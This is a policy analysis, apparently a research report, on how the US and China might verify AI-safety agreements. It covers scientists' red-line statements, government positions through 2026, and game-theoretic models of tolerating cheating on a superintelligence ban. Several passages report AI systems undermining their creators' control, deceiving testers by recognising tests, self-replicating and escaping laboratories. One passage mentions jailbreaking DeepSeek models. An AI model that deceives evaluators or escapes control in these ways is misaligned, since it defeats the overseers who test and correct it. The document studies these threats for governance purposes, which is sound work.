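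National safety authorities would then meet in an international body, which would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, such as registering models. Later the body could set standards for verifying that each state enforces its rules at home. Other states could close their markets to a state that did not enforce them.

The last step would be for states to verify each other's claims directly, including declarations of large training runs and claims to be following the agreed safety rules. The signatories wrote only that future methods "may" allow this. They mentioned independent audits, software that keeps a record for auditors, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for the research through international funds, and researchers from several countries to try to defeat the methods before anyone relied on them.

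Inspectors can check a declared training run largely by accounting for chip-hours, but a safety case is an argument about how a system will behave. To judge that argument, foreign inspectors might need design details that the developer considers trade secrets and the army considers useful. The signatories hoped that privacy-preserving methods would help. For instance, a state might prove that it had run an agreed test on a particular model and reported the true result, without handing over the model. But this would not rule out that the model had recognized the test.

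Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in the United States and China appear to be retreating from more ambitious regulation because each country fears falling behind the other. So even a government that adopts domestic safety rules because it fears losing control of AI may need to verify what its rival is doing in order to keep those rules.

The Venice signatories asked for methods that would let states "rigorously verify" safety claims. They did not say how many undetected violations a government that fears uncontrollable AI should accept.

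### Shanghai and the Global Call

At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They had previously described the danger as largely in the future. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Fu Ying, Dan Hendrycks (co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*), and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, also signed.

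The signatories wanted developers to test their systems rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design, and for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. An international body would coordinate standards and verification.

The emphasis on actions makes the red lines easier to verify in one respect. Inspectors can look for an action in a system's records, while an ability may leave no trace until somebody tests for it. But an inspection is of little use once a system has escaped. To prevent an action, a developer has to show beforehand that its system will not take it, and a deceptive system can pass the kind of tests this requires. Research into safe design matters because it might give inspectors something to examine besides the system's behaviour.

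In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, a much larger group took up the demand. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including Yao, Zhang, Hinton, Bengio, 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's head of information security. More than 90 organisations joined them, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

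The organisers argue that even rival governments could agree on red lines, because these are the lowest common denominator and no government wants a disaster that crosses borders. They do not endorse any particular line, but their examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance, and on chatbots that pretend to be human. A state could want mass surveillance banned without worrying about losing control of AI. The list of signatories is impressive partly because they did not have to agree on which lines they meant.

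### London and Singapore

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders among the signatories. This time the signatories concentrated on misuse. They warned that, on current trends, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after.

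Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese. The signatories said that leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, have a special responsibility to coordinate. They asked each power to develop its own capacity to test advanced systems for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. They also asked governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted countries to share warnings about attacks and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to make a pathogen.

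These measures do not require one state to inspect another. The English text uses "verification" only for checking users' identities and for proving mathematically that software is correct. Loss of control comes up in the closing paragraph, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead" of which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

The scientists were probably still worried about systems escaping control, since they had spent their previous meeting on that risk, but they considered cyberattacks more urgent. Governments may also find it easier to cooperate against criminals, because neither side has to give up its best systems. But such an agreement would do little to reveal a secret training run.

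The London signatories described AI capabilities close to those the group had wanted to forbid in the Beijing red lines two years earlier, but they did not mention red lines or say whether any system had crossed one. They wrote that some leading AI systems could now carry out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks. They also cited controlled studies in which AI gave people substantially more help with planning virology experiments than the internet alone. Unless somebody has the authority to declare a breach, a system could openly cross a red line without consequences.

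*The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, published in July, is about research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and all four IDAIS founders sat on the steering committee. The contributors use "verification" to mean assessing whether a system works as specified, not checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. A treaty might need both, because even a perfect proof that one system is safe would not show that its owner was not hiding another.

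Still, several of the contributors' research priorities would help treaty inspectors. They want tests that work on models that can recognise a test, and ways to verify AI oversight that developers have handed to other AI systems. They think systems that undermine control are already a major practical obstacle to safety testing. But they describe their text as "not a policy document" and do not set out who should inspect whom.

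### How much governments have listened

None of these scientists can commit a state to anything. They also don't represent their whole profession, since people who attend a meeting on AI safety are likely to be worried about AI already. Even among the more than 20 participants in the first dialogue, only some signed, according to Tsinghua AIR (2023).

The scientists have had access to people in power. On the second day of the Beijing meeting they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice they presented their proposals to policy experts and former heads of state. Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in forming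 policies. Zhang is in a position to know, but has an interest in the dialogues' success and did not name any of the policies.

The Shanghai participants also met senior officials. Around the same time, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo, which is near the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official accounts do not specify which risks the participants discussed. The organisers describe no comparable meetings with American officials.

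Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist, had more direct access to China's leaders, having briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, Zheng warned in a Shanghai speech that once AI systems took charge of their own training, they could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng added that hasty deployment might give a country a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. We can infer that China's leaders chose to hear from an expert who already took loss of control seriously or came to soon afterwards. We don't know whether Zheng raised the risk in April or whether the Politburo agreed.

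There is reason to doubt that such advice has changed Chinese priorities much. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a government-backed coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government supports it mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is economic growth through AI. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) likewise finds that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning their ambitions into influence.

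Unofficial meetings can be useful even when governments do not adopt their proposals. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that such meetings reduce misjudgements at a time when many official channels between China and the United States have weakened. Scientists can also change what happens in their own laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, has worked with Concordia AI on a set of red lines and early-warning signs for dangers including self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. A follow-up technical report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against these red lines and warning signs.

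## What the American and Chinese governments say they fear

Within weeks of the scientists' first meeting near Oxford, the American and Chinese governments endorsed a statement that mentioned the same danger. Britain had invited both to the first in a series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the 28 countries represented there and the European Union wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse of the most capable AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They thought either could cause catastrophic harm.

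The Declaration's signatories promised very little in response. They encouraged developers to be open, as far as the context allowed, about their plans for measuring and containing dangerous abilities. They accepted that each government would write its own policies and that these might differ. Nobody agreed to stop doing anything, so inspectors would have had nothing to check. But the Declaration shows that in 2023 the American and Chinese governments were both willing to name loss of control as a danger to every country.

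The American government largely stopped warning about uncontrollable AI in 2025 and partly resumed in 2026. Chinese leaders have kept saying that AI must stay under human control. Neither government has said much about how one country could check what another is doing.

### The American change of language in 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required American developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. This was the closest thing the United States had to a compute threshold with mandatory declarations, although developers reported only to their own government.

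In February, at the third summit in the Bletchley series, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned against relying on technology from authoritarian governments. His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, so he evidently had China in mind.

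China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the statement did not cover national security enough, so the American refusal is weaker evidence of indifference to risk than it might seem.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept much of its old work, including testing American models, by voluntary agreement with their developers, for abilities that could help someone make biological weapons or break into computers. Lutnick also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for back doors in them, and guard against foreign regulation of American products.

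*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July with "Winning the Race" on its cover, also includes research on how to understand and control AI systems. It says developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. Officials were concerned about unpredictable AI mainly as an obstacle to wider use of AI.

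Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the administration rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This ruled out the kind of body the Venice signatories had in mind.

### What Washington still wanted to verify

A government can reject global rules and still want to know what its rival is doing. The Action Plan recommends that officials explore ways to verify where advanced AI chips are, to keep them out of "countries of concern". The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions.

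A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a coded message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, round trip, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, as its buyer claims, but it cannot be in Shanghai. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

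Scher and Thiergart instead wanted to track chips so that no state could assemble a secret data centre. The American plan would catch only chips that end up in the wrong country, so it would not flag a chip in Texas, however dangerous the system it was helping to train.

The Chinese government reacted to such ideas with suspicion. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold to Chinese customers. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. This suspicion would be an obstacle to any future treaty that relies on devices inside chips, and each attempt to use such devices against China alone probably makes it harder to overcome.

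CAISI's tests of Chinese models had a similar purpose. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. One of them complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The testers also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims about four times as often as the American ones.

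Everyone has reason to worry about a model that helps criminals as readily as DeepSeek's did. But CAISI also counted political claims, which a government that feared only misuse or loss of control would not do, and Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI could test the models without China's consent because DeepSeek had published them.

Trump took a different position on biological weapons. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke, he promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Governments spent years drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories, but the Bush administration rejected it in 2001,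 arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk.

This looks like common-danger verification, because an engineered disease could easily spread back to the country that made it and Trump spoke of preventing disasters. Rivalry is also involved, since the US government has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping biological weapons programmes. Trump didn't explain how AI would do the checking. It might search trade records, satellite images and scientific papers for signs of a weapons programme. Whatever the method, inspectors would be using AI to check for biological weapons rather than checking AI itself.

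The American government was clearly still interested in verification in 2025. It wanted to know where chips were and what Chinese models could do, and it was prepared to propose the kind of inspections that an earlier Republican administration had turned down. It was much less interested in checking what American laboratories were training, which a government worried about losing control of AI would most want to check. Officials who put the chance of losing control close to zero could defend these choices as consistent, because on that assumption a large American training run is simply an advantage.

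### What Chinese officials mean by control

Chinese officials have used nearly the same phrase since before the Bletchley summit. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which calls for AI to always remain under human control and for AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. Xi Jinping used the same words about human control when speaking with Trump in November 2026.

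Technical bodies have been more specific. In September 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which listed the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This is close to the red lines on replication and power seeking that the scientists had presented to Chinese officials in Beijing six months earlier. The second edition, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

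At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway and said that a driver who is not sure of the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's highest body. He also warned against disorderly competition between countries, but he did not suggest how one country might check another's AI safety measures.

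Ding's comparison also allows for rapid AI development, since a driver checks the brakes in order to go faster. The Chinese government has invested heavily in AI while issuing these warnings. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the government's immediate priority is economic growth, which fits Ding's remarks well.

"Control" has more than one meaning in Chinese policy. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. He also called for basic hardware and software that were "independent and controllable", a stock phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. China could achieve that kind of control by making its own chips, but that would not stop an AI system from escaping its makers. The Communist Party, which censors the internet, may also want AI to be controllable in the sense that it says nothing forbidden. The framework's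 language about self-copying systems can only refer to loss of control, but a leader's general call for controllable AI may mean something else.

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The plan calls on countries to assess risks promptly, build systems for testing AI, share information about threats and respond to emergencies together. It also calls for research into making AI more transparent and its outputs traceable, partly to prevent misuse. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

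These measures would make it easier to learn what AI systems can do, but China's plan has no limit on training runs and no procedure for one state to verify another's claims. The Venice signatories wanted such verification to follow national checks and common standards, and the plan covers some of those.

The Chinese government inspects its own AI developers. Companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in China have to register it and pass a security assessment before release. Officials use these assessments largely to control political content, but the process has given the state staff, legal powers and routine access to developers that the American government lacks. If Chinese leaders decided to look for dangerous abilities as well, they would have less to set up, but other states would still have to trust the results they reported.

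China's steadier language may not reflect a stronger fear. A country that trails in AI has an interest in limits that slow the leader, and it can gain support abroad by sounding more responsible than Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at its Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. None of this shows that Chinese officials are insincere, but a state with no fear of losing control of AI could have made most of the same speeches.

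### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, before Trump returned to office. Later that year, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that they might discuss this understanding in more detail.

China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. But the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026.

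Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in trade talks with China, then became the administration's main voice on the subject. QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion piece from the week of the Beijing meeting, reports that Bessent named weaponization and "runaway AI" as two risks that needed the leaders' attention. "Runaway AI" roughly means loss of control, and Bessent was raising it 15 months after Vance's speech.

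Bessent doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading the race, Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, so he did not think the danger alone would have brought them together. He expected to write American practices and values into the safeguards and "then roll those out to the world".

Bessent may have meant that China would see no reason to talk if it were ahead, or that Washington would refuse to negotiate while behind. On either reading, cooperation depends on who is ahead. A government that feared only loss of control would have wanted talks even more urgently if China were ahead, because a reckless leading developer in Beijing could endanger Americans as easily as one in California.

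At the Beijing meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) describes their exchanges as constructive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit has a heading about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. By July, officials were planning the first round of the dialogue. Asia Times reported that the agenda for the leaders' next meeting would include protecting intellectual property and managing the risks of the most advanced models. Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest to a fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

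On 14 September, nine days before Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". American and Chinese officials still discussed AI a week later, during a round of trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and in-depth.

At the state visit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, includes both decisions in its seventh item. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

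The American version is almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where China writes "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions side by side. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told people to use "super intelligence" instead. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its name doesn't show that the two governments agreed to discuss limits on artificial superintelligence in the strict sense.

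Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump had told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasted Trump's repeated dismissal of the danger with Xi's more measured insistence on human control.

### Shenzhen

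Trump's position softened in the autumn. In early November, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. A limit that bound both countries equally could meet this condition, but Trump would need a way to know that China was complying.

Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. A government concerned only with rivalry would hesitate to share its testing methods, so his remarks are better evidence of concern about a common danger than anything American officials had offered in 2025.

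Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. So the administration was trying to slow China's AI development in the same week that it was preparing to discuss shared dangers with China's president.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence about AI, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports no remarks about AI by Trump. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any.

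The same day, in front of the other leaders, Trump opposed global regulation of AI. Bloomberg reported that he conceded AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents' approaches as contrasting. The approaches may be more alike than they sound, since neither president has proposed a binding limit on his own country's laboratories.

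The most specific claim about the meeting came from Bessent the next day, in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents wanted people to be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and had agreed not to let AI act by itself in major military actions. He listed this among the trip's main achievements.

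Bessent then said that this had "nothing to do with competition". He thought rivalry between the two countries would not affect the agreement because both sides accepted that no major military operation should start unless a human was involved. In the same interview, he defended the chip restrictions and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

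Bessent's distinction is reasonable as far as motives go, but competition could still affect the agreement. Neither president would want a machine to start a war with the other by mistake, whoever is ahead in AI. But a commander who lets AI act alone may react faster than one who waits for a person to approve each step, so keeping the promise could be a disadvantage in battle. A government that doubted that the other was keeping the promise might be tempted to remove people from its own decisions.

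The written record does not confirm Bessent's account. Xinhua's report includes Xi's general sentence about human control but does not mention military decisions. Voice of America noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen, but *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and a statement against nuclear war. The presidents may well have agreed on what Bessent described, but they will have no text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

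### Whether anyone can check what they agreed

| What the governments have agreed or announced | What would break it | How the other side might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons (2024) | A state hands the decision to an AI system | Spies or defectors |
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (2026) | A state stops attending | It would be obvious |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents (2026) | A state keeps quiet about a serious incident | A leak, or damage outside that state |
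| Exchanges on how to test models before release (expected, according to Bessent) | A state withholds its best methods | It might never find out |
| Human involvement in major military operations (2026, according to Bessent) | An AI system launches an operation by itself | Spies or defectors, and perhaps an implausibly fast reaction |

Neither government can reliably check any of this except attendance at meetings. The two governments have also not agreed to limit what their laboratories may train, so inspectors would have no register to examine or threshold to apply.

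The military promise would be hard to verify even if the presidents had written it down. A missile looks the same on radar whether a person or a computer ordered its launch. A state could show the other side signed records of every human approval, but the records would come from its own command system, and no army wants to reveal how that works. An inspector who found a control requiring human approval would still need to know that nobody could disable it in wartime.

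It is also unclear what the promise covers, because Bessent referred first to "any" military decisions and then to "major" actions. Some warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A ban on any military decision made without a person would outlaw these guns, which navies have used for decades. If the promise covers only major actions, the two sides would have to agree on which actions those are.

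The word "involved" is just as loose. The South China Morning Post reported that the US military used AI more extensively in the war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, and that one of the systems, Maven, gathers data and recommends possible operations. An officer who approves a recommendation after a few seconds' thought is involved, so the United States could probably keep the promise, as Bessent worded it, without changing anything it does. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

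Even a perfectly kept promise about military operations would not remove most of the danger of losing control of AI. A developer could train a system that copies itself, deceives its testers and escapes, even if no general had delegated anything to it. Requiring human approval of missile launches matters a great deal for preventing accidental war, but it only limits how people use existing AI systems.

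The incident channel relates more closely to the fear of uncontrollable AI. If an experimental system escaped from a laboratory near Beijing and began breaking into computers around the world, a quick warning would help American companies block it and might also persuade Washington that the attack was an accident. Each government has some reason to send such a warning, because it would want the other's help and would not want to be blamed for an act of war.

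But the channel carries only what a government chooses to report. If one government stays silent for a year, the other cannot tell whether nothing has gone wrong or officials are hiding an embarrassing failure. Those officials may not know about a failure themselves, since a laboratory can keep an incident from its own government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, a government that failed to report one could plausibly say that it had not thought the incident serious enough.

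Shared tests could eventually be more useful for verification. For example, if American and Chinese testers used the same test for self-copying, each side could run it on the other's published models and compare the results with what the developer had reported. This would catch some false claims without sending inspectors into laboratories. It would not work on secret models or ones that recognise the test, but it would give the two governments some practice in checking each other's statements about AI.

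## The argument that shared fear makes some cheating tolerable

If a superintelligence would endanger its builder along with everyone else, a government has less to gain from cheating on a ban and less reason to suspect that its rival will cheat. The agreement could then survive even if inspectors missed a good deal of cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument, in response to proposals for an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

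The argument gives a good explanation of why a frightened government would not want to cheat, but a weaker one of how much cheating by others that government could accept.

### From the case for racing to the case for restraint

Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from the people they criticize. One is that artificial superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. To do that, superintelligence would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. The other assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should regard a race as extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

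The first is war, because Chinese leaders would have reason to attack American data centres before an American project that could leave China defenceless succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not grasp the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. But if China did not grasp the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, think secrecy unlikely, and a race that China expected to win would be too close to leave time for safety. They recall that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

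The second reason is loss of control. A system able to overpower the world's armies would be a disaster for its own builder if it escaped. Escape would also be more likely, because a leap sudden enough to give a decisive advantage would leave engineers little time to adapt their control methods. The third reason is that whoever controlled the system could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American project might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

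Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, and would build one only if it expected the other to. This is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so inspectors have to reassure governments more than deter them. They write that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They suggest it might mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other comply.

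### How much suspicion their numbers allow

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with scores, where higher is better. A state's own score depends on what both states do:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state builds | 2 | 1 |

In the December 2024 version of their paper, the 2 and the 0 in the table are swapped. With those figures, a state would do best to hold back no matter what the other did, so there would be no dilemma. But the accompanying text says a state should build if the other does, so the table appears to contain a mistake.

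Let *r* be a state's confidence that the other is holding back. On average, the state scores 10*r* if it also holds back and 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*, if it builds. Holding back is better when *r* is more than 1/9, so the state should keep the agreement even if it thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the other is cheating.

This high tolerance depends on two differences in the table. A state that cheats on a complying state scores 8 points less than if it had complied (2 instead of 10), while a state that complies with a cheat scores only 1 point less than if it had cheated too (0 instead of 1). A state can therefore accept a chance of up to 8/(8 + 1), or 89 per cent, that the other will cheat. If a state that complied alone scored −50 instead of 0, the limit would be 8/(8 + 51), about 14 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is nearly as bad as being at a rival's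 mercy, because it would probably end in war or loss of control. That may be so, but the tolerance then depends on how bad a race would be, and the scores are only an assumption about that.

In another of their examples, much less suspicion is enough to make the United States build a superintelligence. It is about to build one and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence equally disastrous whether or not China can control it. A government that puts survival first will therefore build, since a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance.

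Katzke and Futerman use this example to explain why a state might knowingly risk human extinction. The example also implies a standard for inspectors, who would have to bring the 20 per cent below 10 before the United States would hold back. If American engineers cut their own risk to 2 per cent, the inspectors would have to bring the Chinese risk below 2. The state can accept a chance of cheating no larger than its own chance of disaster. Adding a 5 per cent chance that building would start a war raises the limit to 14.5 per cent, still far below 89.

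### A model in which the fear can vary

To see how tolerance changes with fear, imagine two equally capable states. Each decides whether to build a superintelligence without seeing what the other is doing. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and the letters have new meanings:

- *A* is what a state gains if it alone builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it.
- *L* is what a state loses if its rival does so.
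- *C* is what each state loses in a catastrophe.
- *p* is the chance that any one system escapes control.

If neither state builds, both score zero. A state that cheats while its rival holds back scores (1 − *p*)*A* − *pC* on average, so it gains by cheating only if (1 − *p*)*A* is greater than *pC*. The rival loses *pC* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If both build, either system could escape, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If neither escapes, each state wins half the time.

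Let *A* be 20, *L* 60 and *C* 100. Losing to the rival then does much more harm than winning does good, and a catastrophe is worse still.

| Chance that a system escapes (*p*) | Score for building alone | Score for holding back alone | Score if both build | Chance of cheating at which a state stops holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +14 | −62 | −27.8 | It never holds back |
| 0.2 | −4 | −68 | −48.8 | 17% |
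| 0.3 | −16 | −72 | −60.8 | 59% |
| 0.4 | −28 | −76 | −71.2 | 85% |
| 0.6 | −52 | −84 | −87.2 | It always holds back |

When *p* is below 1/6, a state does better to build whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is between 1/6 and 1/2, they are in a trust dilemma. When *p* is above 1/2, a state does better to hold back even if it is certain that its rival is building, because a second project would add more danger than it removed.

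Suppose *p* = 0.3 and a state thinks its rival will cheat with probability *c*. If the state holds back, its expected loss is 72*c*. If it builds, it loses 16 if the rival holds back and 60.8 if the rival builds, so its expected loss is 16 + 44.8*c*. The two expected losses are equal when *c* is 16/27.2, or about 59 per cent.

The model supports Katzke and Futerman up to a point. A government that is frightened enough can keep an agreement despite strong suspicions. But the limit on tolerable suspicion rises steeply, from 17 to 85 per cent as *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.4, and experts' estimates of the danger span a much wider range than that change in *p*. A negotiator who knew only that both governments were worried could not tell whether inspectors needed to give them strong assurance or almost none.

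### Three meanings of tolerance

Tolerance for cheating can mean at least three things here. One is the rival's temptation, which is what it expects to gain by cheating on a state that complies. In the table, this gain falls from +14 to −52 as fear rises. Another is a state's breaking point, which is how likely its rival must be to cheat before it stops holding back. The breaking point rises with fear. Both changes support the argument that shared fear makes verification easier.

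Each violation also does more harm as *p* rises. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses 62 when *p* is 0.05, 72 when it is 0.3 and 84 when it is 0.6. A frightened state is less likely to cheat or to face a rival that cheats, but it suffers more from any cheating that does occur.

A state can therefore stay in an agreement and still badly want better inspections. At *p* = 0.3, a state that sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival is cheating is below its breaking point and holds back, but it expects to lose 36. If inspectors correctly lowered that estimate to 25 per cent, the expected loss would halve. The breaking point shows when the agreement would collapse, but a government deciding whether verification is adequate also has to consider how much harm it might suffer before then.

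The contrast is sharper for a government that fears only loss of control, not a rival's success, so that *L* is zero. At *p* = 0.3, it would hold back even if it knew that the rival was building, because a second project would raise the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 51 per cent. In that sense it would tolerate any amount of cheating. But each violation would still bring it an expected loss of 30, compared with 5 at *p* = 0.05, so it would have strong reason to look for another way to stop the rival.

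### Disputes about the prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement to hold back would be extremely unstable, because governments worried enough to take safety seriously would also see that falling months behind could be permanent. Hunter Ash, who rejects most worries about AI safety, argues that a government can respond to a nuclear attack but not to a rival's superintelligence once it has been switched on. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

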